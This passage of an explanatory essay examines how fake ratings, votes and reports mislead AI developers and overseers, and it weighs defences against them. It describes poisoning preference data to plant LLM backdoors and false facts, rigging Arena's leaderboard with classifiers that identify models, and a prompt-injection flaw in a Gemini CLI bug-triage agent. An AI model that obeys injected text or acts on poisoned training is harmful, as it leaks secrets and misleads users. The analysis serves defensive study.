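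*SAFER* instead breaks down a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, such as ones related to safety, and uses them to find suspect comparisons. This helps with bad preferences about safety, but a false statement about a share price may not involve any such feature.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge model can prefer an uncorrected answer, so filtering out every rating that a strong model disagrees with would also remove some of the corrections that make user feedback useful.

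A filter for harmful conversations would also catch sincere praise for harmful answers. In two large collections of real chats, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. Some of those users were presumably pleased that the model had broken its rules. They weren't attacking the model, but training on their praise would teach it to break its rules again.

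### Limiting what one user can change

If the number of false ratings matters, the simplest defence is to limit how many each person can contribute. With a cap of five per training round, the attacker who needs 200 must have 40 accounts or wait 40 rounds. At Cursor's pace, 40 rounds might take little more than a week, so a cap over a longer period would be safer. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from using 40 fake accounts, which would require a way to verify identity.

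Research on privacy offers a stricter version of the cap. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would come out almost the same if one record were missing from its data. This limits how much a poisoned record can change the model, as well as how much the model can reveal about a record. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one record, but e^200 for 200 records from the same person, which is too large to be a useful limit.

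So the privacy guarantee has to cover users, but for ratings it mostly doesn't yet. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary DPO while protecting each preference record, and lists protection for each user as future work. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) provided user-level protection for ordinary text, partly by sampling a fixed number of each user's records during training. It aimed to protect people's data, and neither paper shows that its method would stop feedback poisoning.

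A company could also use votes without training on the individual answers. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, make small random changes to a model, ask which version does better, and keep only the overall result. The comparison could be an A/B test in which users vote. If *s* people vote in each of *b* comparisons and an attacker can falsify *m* votes each time, the chance that the attacker changes the final model is at most

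b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

With a million voters and 100 false votes, that is 8% for one comparison and 80% for ten. Protection grows with the square root of the number of voters, so if the attacker gets ten times as many false votes, the company needs about a hundred times as many voters to keep the same protection. These are worst cases, in which the two versions are almost tied. But the researchers' experiments used a few hundred evaluations each, and over that many rounds the guarantee would place no limit on the effect of 100 false votes.

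I suspect the better protection here, which the formula leaves out, is that voters can only choose between versions the company has made. Votes therefore can't add a made-up thing like the wag to the model's knowledge unless one of those versions already treats it as real. The drawback is that the model learns very little from each comparison.

Some companies already limit their use of ratings for reasons other than manipulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot in production, discusses models that predict whether a user will click thumbs-up. The developers judged these models unsuitable as a direct training target because sincere ratings are also biased, for example by people's habit of clicking thumbs-up at a friendly goodbye. They used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. This should also reduce the influence of false ratings,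 though the developers were not thinking of attackers.

Economists and voting theorists prefer to remove raters' incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training rule as strategyproof if no rater can bring a model closer to their own preferences by misreporting them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary preference learning is not strategyproof, because raters can gain by exaggerating, like voters in an election, and suggests rules that are harder to exploit. These rules would help against activists who overstate their views to influence a model. They offer less protection against someone who sincerely wants the model to spread false financial news, because that person can do harm by rating honestly.

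### Training that tolerates false ratings

Another approach is to limit the harm done by false ratings that get through. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) relies on the fact that, in simple models trained with DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair shifts the training signal by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The defender can therefore rank all the pairs by potential damage before training, without knowing which ones are false, and drop the most dangerous or give them less weight.

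The test used 160,000 comparisons, 30% of which an attacker had flipped. It measured how far the resulting model ended up from the one that clean data would have produced, with 0 meaning identical. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, the distance was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 when the defender gave those pairs less weight, and 0.018 when the defender dropped them.

That last figure overstates how well the defence works, since the attacker and the defender apparently used much the same ranking to choose pairs. Against a cleverer attacker steering the model towards a particular goal, dropping pairs and restraining the model's movement together gave 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the restraint alone. In smaller, more realistic attacks, the harm from dropping good data could outweigh the benefit. The defender also must guess an upper limit on the number of false labels, and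 the guarantee fails if the guess is too low.

Like Yang and colleagues, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) mostly studies models far simpler than a chatbot. It considers an attacker who adjusts the poisoned data as training goes on, and calculates a provable upper limit on the damage to a simple reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness and correctness. An attacker on a product that retrains every few hours could adapt this way by checking whether the latest version had begun to repeat the false claim. The result does not give a comparable limit for a full-sized language model.

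In larger models, the training method affects whether false preferences can plant a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted backdoors in models of up to 8 billion parameters, which then complied with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. They compared DPO with the older method, which first trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. False preferences alone planted the backdoor under DPO when they made up 2% of the pairs, but failed under the older method even at 5%.

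This is in tension with the weak DPO result for the invented animal. It is also in tension with *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical analysis in which DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than the older method does when the attacker's goal is far from that model. The attacks differ too much to rank the methods definitively, because a trigger phrase teaches the model a new behavior on inputs nobody else uses, while a false fact has to compete with what the model already knows.

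A training process can be vulnerable even if one of its stages resists poisoning by itself. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the example answers that a model learns from before preference training. Clean preference training afterwards reduced that backdoor's success to nearly zero. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor came back, even under the older route that had resisted each attack separately. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the example refusals and 1% of the preferences worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the preferences alone. A company that draws both its example answers and its preferences from user conversations would be exposed at both stages, and testing each stage separately wouldn't reveal the combined weakness.

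### Checking for changed answers

After training, the company can still check the model for damage before releasing it, but general benchmarks are a poor way to do this. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% after the researchers trained it directly on false claims, even though it then chose the false option 97% of the time.

A more promising test would start from the ratings. The company could list the subjects that drew unusually many ratings since the last update, ask the old and new versions the same plain questions about each, and have staff review the answers that changed. Multiple-choice questions should come first, because in *LLM Hypnosis* they showed that the model's doubts about the wag had disappeared while its free answers still looked normal. For code, the company could have both versions write the same thousand small programs and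 run a security scanner over them, which would clearly show a jump in programs that skip the server check.

Software asks the questions and compares most of the answers, so such a test could fit into a release cycle of a few hours. It would still miss a backdoor triggered only by a phrase that isn't in the test. It would also flag many legitimate changes, because the world changes and models improve, so someone would have to tell corrected facts from planted ones. If a change turns out to be planted, the company can remove the ratings on that subject and retrain from the previous version, as long as it has recorded which ratings went into each update.

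## Fake reports and votes meant to mislead decision-makers

Unlike poisoned ratings, which affect a model's training whether or not anyone believes them, other fake feedback works only if it convinces someone. That person might be a product manager deciding whether to withdraw an update, a regulator deciding whom to investigate, or a customer choosing between two models.

Many people could gain from misleading decision-makers. A rival of the invented coding-assistant company would want the company's update withdrawn in the week a large customer chooses a supplier. A developer gains from high scores, which it can quote in its advertising. Campaigners who want a rule tightened could report harms that never happened, and an industry group that wants it loosened could send a regulator praise from customers who don't exist. Gamblers have a motive too, because prediction markets take bets on which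 company's model will top a public ranking. One Reddit user claimed to have won thousands of dollars by voting for the model they had bet on. The ranking's operators replied that their safeguards filter out such votes, but outsiders can't check either account.

### Setting off an alarm, or dulling it

The hypothetical company averages 40 reports of file problems a week, and its alarm goes off at 59. Twenty fake reports would raise an average week to 60 and set off the alarm about 58% of the time, and thirty would set it off almost every time. Deleted folders are counted separately, and four fake reports are enough to set off that alarm. Narrow categories like this one help catch rare faults early, but they also take the fewest fake reports to trigger.

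Suppose a company receives twenty fake reports that its AI assistant deleted a folder without being asked. The reports do little damage if the company checks them privately against its session records. A report with no session attached gives engineers nothing to find, and an attacker who stages a real session has to ask the assistant to delete the folder, so the transcript will show the request. A regulator has no transcripts, and screenshots are easy to doctor, so it could take weeks to disprove twenty consistent stories. If a newspaper publishes the number of reports first, customers may leave before anyone has checked them.

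A patient attacker can do the reverse and use fake reports to hide a real fault. Suppose a company usually gets 40 reports a week, and somebody adds 20 fakes every week for several months. The company comes to regard 60 as normal and raises its alarm threshold to about 83. If the fakes then stop and a real fault adds 40 reports to the usual 40, the alarm will go off that week about 40% of the time, compared with 99% under the old threshold. A developer could use this trick against a regulator that watches complaint counts. The regulator's best protection is to find out why a baseline has risen before accepting the new one.

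### Voting on which model is best

Researchers have measured this kind of manipulation best on leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

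chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning a matchup, and a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Arena's software picks the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

The votes are fair only if voters don't know which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether voters could find out. Asking "Who are you?" identified the maker of each of the seven models they tried more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes where an answer names its model, so the researchers looked for subtler clues. They chose 200 prompts of each of eight types, including ordinary chat in several languages, coding and mathematics, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For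 each prompt, they trained a simple classifier to recognise one target model from the words in its answers. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using the length of the answers instead gave an accuracy of 63% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The attacker can then send those prompts to Arena, vote for the target whenever it appears, and otherwise abstain. The researchers simulated this on about 1.7 million real votes, assuming 95% accuracy, without affecting the live ranking.

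| Goal | Votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Push the first-placed model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Lift the fifth-placed model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Lift the last of 129 models by four places | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send so many prompts because any one of 129 models appears in only about one battle in 65.

Low-ranked models are easier to move partly because they have fewer votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can appear on the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, though it typically has more. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally rated models, 100 fake wins raise its rating by about 32 points. If it has won half of 50,000, they add less than one point. So a new model is easiest to promote at its launch, when it gets the most attention. Arena may also show new models more often, in which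 case an attacker would need fewer prompts.

#### Using every vote

Attackers can raise a target model's rank by voting on battles it isn't in. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that all the ratings depend on one another. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its rating falls and the target may overtake it. An attacker who recognises every model can therefore use every battle. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, this moved the target up about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own battles. The target still gained five or six places when it never appeared in a battle.

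The paper's summary refers to "hundreds" of votes, but these results took 20,000, and the target models started at around 90th place. Recognising every model is also harder than recognising one. The classifier picked the right model out of 25 in nearly 80% of cases. It also identified at least 22 out of 30 answers correctly for each of three models tested through Arena itself, using prompts it hadn't been trained on.

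Methods for identifying which model wrote an answer have since improved. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a small language model to tell a target's answers from deliberately similar imitations. On prompts the attacker had not specially chosen, it recognised three well-known models 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 63% to 89% for counting words. In their simulations, voting against the target's rivals as well as for the target cut the number of prompts needed by about 70%. Rankings of image generators have the same weakness, according to *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026), because each model's pictures for a given prompt tend to look alike.

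#### Close races and private tests

Some rankings are so close that a few odd votes decide them. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never change the leader, and the top two models must have been nearly tied. A buyer should treat such models as equals. MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was sturdier, and changing its top model meant removing 92 of 3,355 judgements.

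Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking when Huang and colleagues wrote, though it would not have known about a well-hidden one. Developers can also improve their scores without fake votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised private tests in which a developer tries several unreleased versions on Arena and publishes only the best result. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs* reports their conclusion that the scores favour a handful of the largest companies. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with those companies. Arena disputed several of the paper's factual claims.

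The arithmetic behind the complaint is sound. With 1,000 votes, chance alone typically moves a rating by about 11 points. If a developer tests ten identical versions, the luckiest will look about 17 points better than it is. Arena still allows several private versions, but it now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This removes the effect of luck, but a developer can still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters, who may like flattery as much as other users do.

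Arena says it has also begun to rank AI agents partly by what users do during a session, such as approving a step, complaining or downloading a file. Faking a whole session takes more effort than clicking a button, though an attacker could have another agent do it.

### What each defence costs an attacker

Huang and colleagues express the price of an attack as

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of prompts × price of a prompt) + cost of the classifier

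They estimate that the classifier costs $440. Without any defences, the attacker would need only one account and the prompts would cost almost nothing, so the classifier would be nearly the whole cost. Arena has always had some protection against bots, so the real cost was higher. The table uses the formula to estimate the cost of moving the fifth-placed model to first with 206,000 prompts. The account price of $3 a month is the estimate in *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) for an X account with a verified phone number. The CAPTCHA price and the limit per account are assumptions.

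| Defence | Added cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) on every prompt, at 0.2 cents each | $412 |
| A limit of 100 prompts per account | $6,180 |
| Counting only votes on new prompts, at $2.20 each | $453,200 |

The last figure is large because Huang and colleagues' classifiers each work for only one prompt, so each new prompt requires training a new classifier. A classifier like Cho and Kim's, which works on prompts it wasn't trained on, would avoid most of that cost. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit on prompts at the number the median user sends, which would stop half of the honest users from voting as much as they do now.

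Arena can also calculate how likely a normal visitor would be to cast the same votes as a given voter, and flag the voters whose votes are least likely. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but attackers who followed the published ranking in those battles looked normal. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. At the 1% threshold that Huang and colleagues used, the test would also flag about 10,000 of a million honest voters.

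Huang and colleagues also propose publishing slightly wrong ratings, so that an attacker who votes in line with them to look normal stands out. This makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else, which is a serious drawback for a site whose only product is the leaderboard.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards surprising results, such as a weak model beating a strong one. Their attack still raised the target model six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also discard honest votes for a model that had improved faster than its rating.

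### Coordinated complaints on social networks

Social networks have dealt with false reports for longer than AI companies have. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that Facebook's owner, Meta, removed for mass reporting. Its members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government, hoping that Facebook would remove their targets. They mostly used their own accounts and duplicates of them, so a search for fake people would have missed many members. Some also set up accounts impersonating their targets, then reported the real accounts as the impostors.

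Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* describes this as turning Facebook's anti-harassment tools into a weapon. Meta's *Security* page lists more than 200 takedowns since 2017, but that total also covers spying, covert propaganda and brigading, in which groups flood someone with hostile comments. It includes only the networks Meta found, so it can't show how often false reporting works. The case still shows why an overseer shouldn't let the number of complaints trigger a removal automatically. A small developer whose model disappears from an app store after 2,000 complaints would be in much the same position as the activists.

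The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Under the relevant part of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must warn the person first, suspend them only for a reasonable period, and judge each case individually. It must consider how many unfounded notices the person has submitted, what share of their notices these make up, and, if it can tell, what they intended.

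The word "manifestly" protects people who make honest mistakes. If a programmer wrongly blames the assistant for a folder that a backup program deleted, the complaint is unfounded but not manifestly so. However, the rule would do little against the twenty fake reports if each came from a different account, because no account would be complaining frequently.

### Accounts, people and track records

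An attacker who needs twenty accounts can buy them. Some companies trust old accounts more than new ones, but Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to age before use. Requiring a phone number raises the price, but twenty accounts at $3 each still cost only $60.

A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential, then puts one on their phone in the form of a secret code. When the person sends a report, the phone combines the code with the company's name to make a pseudonym, and attaches a mathematical proof that the pseudonym came from a valid credential. The same person always has the same pseudonym at that company, so the company can count people instead of accounts. It can't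 learn who they are or link them to their pseudonyms at other companies. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, issues such credentials to people who let it scan their irises.

Requiring proof of personhood makes manipulation much harder for a lone attacker, but a rival with twenty willing employees has twenty credentials, and poor people may sell theirs. The requirement also shuts out honest users who have no suitable phone or don't want their eyes scanned. That might be acceptable for a count that decides whether to withdraw a product, but proof of personhood would be a bad condition for reading a report.

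Overseers can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. The Digital Services Act does this with "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. They can lose that status if too many of their notices are inaccurate. The method suits organisations better than ordinary users, because somebody who loses a folder has probably never reported anything before, and a company that ignored newcomers would ignore most victims. An attacker can also build a good record by reporting a few real typos. Overseers should therefore use a good record to prioritise reports, but still review those from newcomers.

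### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't count votes in the ordinary way. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta uses a similar formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 is "helpful", 0.5 "somewhat helpful" and 0 "not helpful":

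predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating over everything.
- i_u shows how generous the user is.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint, a position on a line that in practice mostly runs from political left to right. The software works it out from the user's past ratings.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same line.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once viewpoint has explained what it can. X shows the note if this exceeds about 0.40.

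Suppose 1,000 users at +0.5 on the line rate a note 1, and ten users at −0.5 rate it 0. The formula fits a straight line through those points, and the line's height in the middle is 0.5. With μ at 0.17 and users of average generosity, i_n is 0.33, so the note stays hidden. If the ten had also rated it 1, the line would be flat at 1 and i_n would be 0.83. A thousand more supporters on one side would change neither result. (The real calculation also pulls every number towards zero, so real scores are lower.)

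This defeats an attacker who only buys votes, so Selvam and colleagues studied one who first makes fake accounts appear to disagree. Each account rates about 100 old notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would. X publishes its code and ratings, so the attacker can train software to predict a note's position from its text. In simulations, 100 fake accounts take positions from −0.4 to +0.4. They then all rate the target note helpful, and the formula treats them as people who rarely agree.

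Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings, for about $30 each. The figure is 7% if the accounts stay within the range they reached in the simulation. None of the notes that X rated unhelpful could pass so cheaply. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score if all of the note's supporters are on one side and the rater is further out on that side, because the rating tilts the line and raises its middle.

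To fix this, X recalculates the score using only ratings that it asked for, and doesn't show the note if the result differs too much from the score based on everybody's ratings. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked a random 1% of users, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost per note to about $3,000. Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula, and X has other safeguards, such as looking for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in showing that it can be repaired.

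An attacker can also use the formula to hide helpful notes. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group stopped X from showing any helpful notes of the kind it targeted once the group reached about 20% of raters. Other notes were unaffected, so X could notice the attack from the sudden shortage of notes on one side.

For AI systems, agreement between opponents would be a useful test of claims that many people can judge, such as whether a model's answers favour one political party, but it is a poor test of harm. For example, if an assistant fails only in Tamil, only people who write in Tamil will report it, and the formula would treat their agreement as the result of a shared viewpoint.

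Surveying a random sample is easier to borrow. The invented company could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users each week whether the assistant had lost any of their files, and an attacker couldn't volunteer to answer. The survey would quickly expose a fake campaign about a supposedly common fault. It would be much less useful for detecting the real folder-deleting fault, which is so rare that there is only a one-in-three chance that any of the 1,000 lost a folder that week.

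### Verified identity and anonymous reporters

Most of these defences work better if the overseer knows who is reporting, but some of the most valuable reporters have good reason to stay anonymous. An employee who describes a fault that their company is hiding could lose their job. Somebody whose chatbot encouraged their eating disorder may not want their name on the transcript. The Digital Services Act asks people who report illegal content for a name and email address, but makes an exception for reports of child sexual abuse material. Huang and colleagues warn that even on a leaderboard, where less is at stake, people may use the site differently once they have to log in. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, proposed making login optional.

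Overseers can accept anonymous reports and still guard against fake ones, because they use reports in two ways. When they count reports, they need to know that each one comes from a different person. When they follow up a single report, they can check what it describes. If an anonymous message gives the exact command and the version of the assistant, an engineer can test it, and if the command deletes folders as reported, the sender's motives don't matter. An overseer could therefore read anonymous reports but leave them out of the counts that set off alarms. A personhood credential, which shows that someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are, would let overseers count some of these reports.

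This arrangement fails when nobody can check the report, for instance when an anonymous employee says that a manager ordered staff to ignore complaints. The overseer then has to judge whether the reporter is credible. A lawyer or ombudsman who knows the reporter's name but doesn't pass it on could vouch that the reporter works there.

### Reports that mislead the software reading them

A false report can also target the model that sorts reports. Language models don't reliably separate the text they are working on from the instructions they should follow, so the model may follow instructions written into a report. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker could use it to get a report rated as urgent or to keep other reports out of the model's summary.

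In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a vulnerability in Google's code repository for Gemini CLI, a coding assistant. Google had an AI agent read and label incoming bug reports, which anyone could file. The agent had access to commands and secret keys, so a report with hidden instructions could have made it publish a key. Google fixed the problem within four days of hearing about it. Aikido advised other companies to give such agents as few powers as possible, keep outsiders' text out of their instructions, and check their output before acting on it.

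For the invented company, that means a sorting model that can only choose a label from a fixed list. A hostile report might still cause the model to mislabel it, but it couldn't affect the other reports. The company would also need a person to read a random sample of the reports the model marked as unimportant, since a successful attack on the labels would otherwise look like a week with few important reports.

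## When more reports arrive than anyone can read

Reviewers can miss the reports that matter even when nobody is trying to deceive them, because reading takes time. Ordinary people can accidentally send more reports than reviewers can read, and AI makes this more likely because a chatbot can write a long, confident complaint in seconds that a person still has to read.

Suppose a team can read 200 reports a day and receives 150, five of which describe severe harm. The team reads every report and finds all five. It then starts to receive 1,800 worthless reports a day as well.

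| Situation | Reports competing for 200 places | Severe reports found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 150 | 5 |
| Flood, and the team reads at random | 1,950 | 0.5 |
| Flood, with a filter that passes 90% of genuine reports and 5% of worthless ones | 225 | 4 |
| Same filter, but half of the worthless reports now pass | 1,035 | 0.9 |

The filter passes 135 of the 150 genuine reports, including an average of 4.5 severe ones, and 90 worthless reports. The team can read 200 of these 225 reports, so it finds an average of four severe ones a day. If worthless reports become better written and half of all worthless reports pass, the team finds fewer than one. Without a filter, the team finds an average of 0.5 a day, and doubling the staff would raise that only to about 1.

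Longer reports do similar damage. If the number of reports stays the same but the average one takes four times as long to read, the team reads 50 of the 150 it receives each day and finds 1.7 of the five severe ones.

Extra reports do harm through dilution, when they are less likely to matter than the old ones. If AI instead helped twice as many people describe real problems, the team would receive 300 reports a day, ten of them severe. Reading 200 at random would find 6.7 of the severe ones on average, more than before.

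Producing reports can cost far less than checking them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI tool scanned a business's software for $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. Contrast Security sells security products, so it has a reason to pick a striking case, but the gap would still be large if the example overstated the difference tenfold.

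### How a flood hides a new fault

A flood of reports also weakens alarms that rely only on the number of reports. The invented coding-assistant company normally gets 40 reports of file problems a week, and its alarm goes off at 59, so a fault that adds 40 reports almost always sets it off.

Now suppose AI-written complaints raise the normal total to 400 a week. The standard deviation rises to 20, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal moves to 460. The same fault brings the total to only about 440, so the alarm goes off in about one week in six. To be caught as reliably as before, a fault would have to add about 110 reports.

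The start of a surge in reports would set off the existing alarm. The danger comes after staff raise the threshold to fit the higher volume. An attacker's steady fake reports can create the same danger, but a popular chatbot that offers to draft complaints could do so without any attacker.

A filter helps here as well. If 360 of the 400 reports are worthless, the filter that passes 90% of genuine reports and 5% of worthless ones leaves 54 reports in a normal week and 90 in a week with the fault. An alarm set at 76 goes off in more than 90% of weeks with the fault. If the filter passes half of the worthless reports, an alarm set by the same rule goes off in about 30% of those weeks.

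Counting reports of deleted folders separately protects the company only if its software sorts reports accurately. Suppose 1,800 people a day complain about a new icon and the software mislabels 1% of those complaints as deleted folders. That adds 126 false entries a week to a category that normally gets one report every two weeks.

### Complaints that AI helped to write

Public bodies already have this problem. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* summarises a Guardian report in which Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, estimated that half of the emails the office receives are "some form of AI". Another interviewee said the longest complaint they knew of was about 200 pages. Staff have to give such complaints the same attention as any other, because there may be a real grievance among the repetition and irrelevant law.

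The total number of information requests in the UK also rose, from under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise. None of these bodies seems to have formally analysed how much of the increase comes from AI, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial. People may also have more to complain about.

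The widest survey, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), used language models to search for surges in demand for government services in 12 countries, and human reviewers checked the results. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met the survey's conditions, the strictest of which was that an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and a few letters there ran to more than 4,000 pages.

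The survey was designed to collect only cases where somebody blamed AI, so it can't show how often AI was the cause. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Officials also notice AI most easily in free text. An AI-assisted request made through tick-boxes and short answers looks like any other, so services that accept only those may be under more pressure than the survey suggests.

Most of the senders were ordinary people acting in good faith, which makes the problem harder to solve. Rosenbaum cites an American study in which 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed signs of AI-written text, and notes that such help may be especially useful to people with weaker English. AI makes it easier for them to report real harm. An overseer who dismissed complaints because they seemed AI-written would turn many of these people away.

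### What happened at curl

The best-documented flood of reports hit curl, a free program for moving data over networks that runs on perhaps 30 billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its small security team receives reports of software flaws rather than complaints about AI, but it has tried most of the available defences, and curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published what happened.

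Starting in 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to be correct, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. One report that year described an attack in convincing detail, but the function it identified as flawed did not exist, and the debugging output it included was invented.

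According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the curl team first required reporters to say on the form whether they had used AI. After the first three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, the team stopped paying for reports.

The number of reports then dropped sharply. But curl had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address. The new site lacked features that the team needed, such as labels and private notes, so curl went back to the old one in March. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, although curl still offered no money for them.

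Most of the reports were now good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share confirmed as security flaws at 15% to 16%, and many of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. The number of reports had doubled and their accuracy had tripled, so they identified at least six times as many real flaws each month.

This made the overload worse, because a real flaw takes hours or days to assess, while a reviewer can often dismiss an invented one. By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

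A filter for worthless reports doesn't help with a flood like this. If the 1,800 extra reports in the earlier example were genuine but minor, the filter would pass 90% of them, and the team would find about 0.5 severe reports a day, the same as if it read reports at random. The team would need to sort reports by severity, which is harder. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a security flaw and at judging how serious a flaw is, though he adds that human reporters are bad at it too.

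In July 2026 curl stopped taking security reports except from customers with paid support contracts, though the public page for ordinary bugs stayed open (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The team feared a flood of reports when the form reopened on 3 August, but seven arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed minor flaw (Stenberg's newsletter, 8 August 2026). That was roughly the normal rate. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while (2026, *What the bliss taught us*).

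The quiet reopening was clearly good for the team, but it is not entirely good news. At the late May rate, about 30 people would have sent reports in July. There was no rush at the reopening, so many of them either gave up or found something else to do. At a 15% confirmation rate, four or five of those 30 reports would have described real flaws.

In curl's case the loss is probably temporary, because many people now run similar AI tools over the same code and somebody else is likely to find the same flaw. But a person who loses a folder, or whose chatbot gives them dangerous advice, may be the only one who can describe what happened. Some people may also wait for a closed form to reopen before they complain. Rosenbaum notes that when Britain's Pensions Ombudsman lost its online form for a while in 2023, complaints surged once it returned, presumably because people with a pension at stake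 have more reason to come back.

Reports flooded curl again in October, at about ten a day for a time. The team began handling minor and medium flaws in public and kept only the serious ones private, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. An AI company could hardly do the same, because users' reports often contain private conversations.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had signed up for, sent the team 45 supposed security flaws in one email, about six weeks' worth at the rate reports were arriving in late May. The service rated 44 of them low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five.

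People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent and most were accurate, so ignoring them would mean ignoring every known flaw.

### Millions of comments to the FCC

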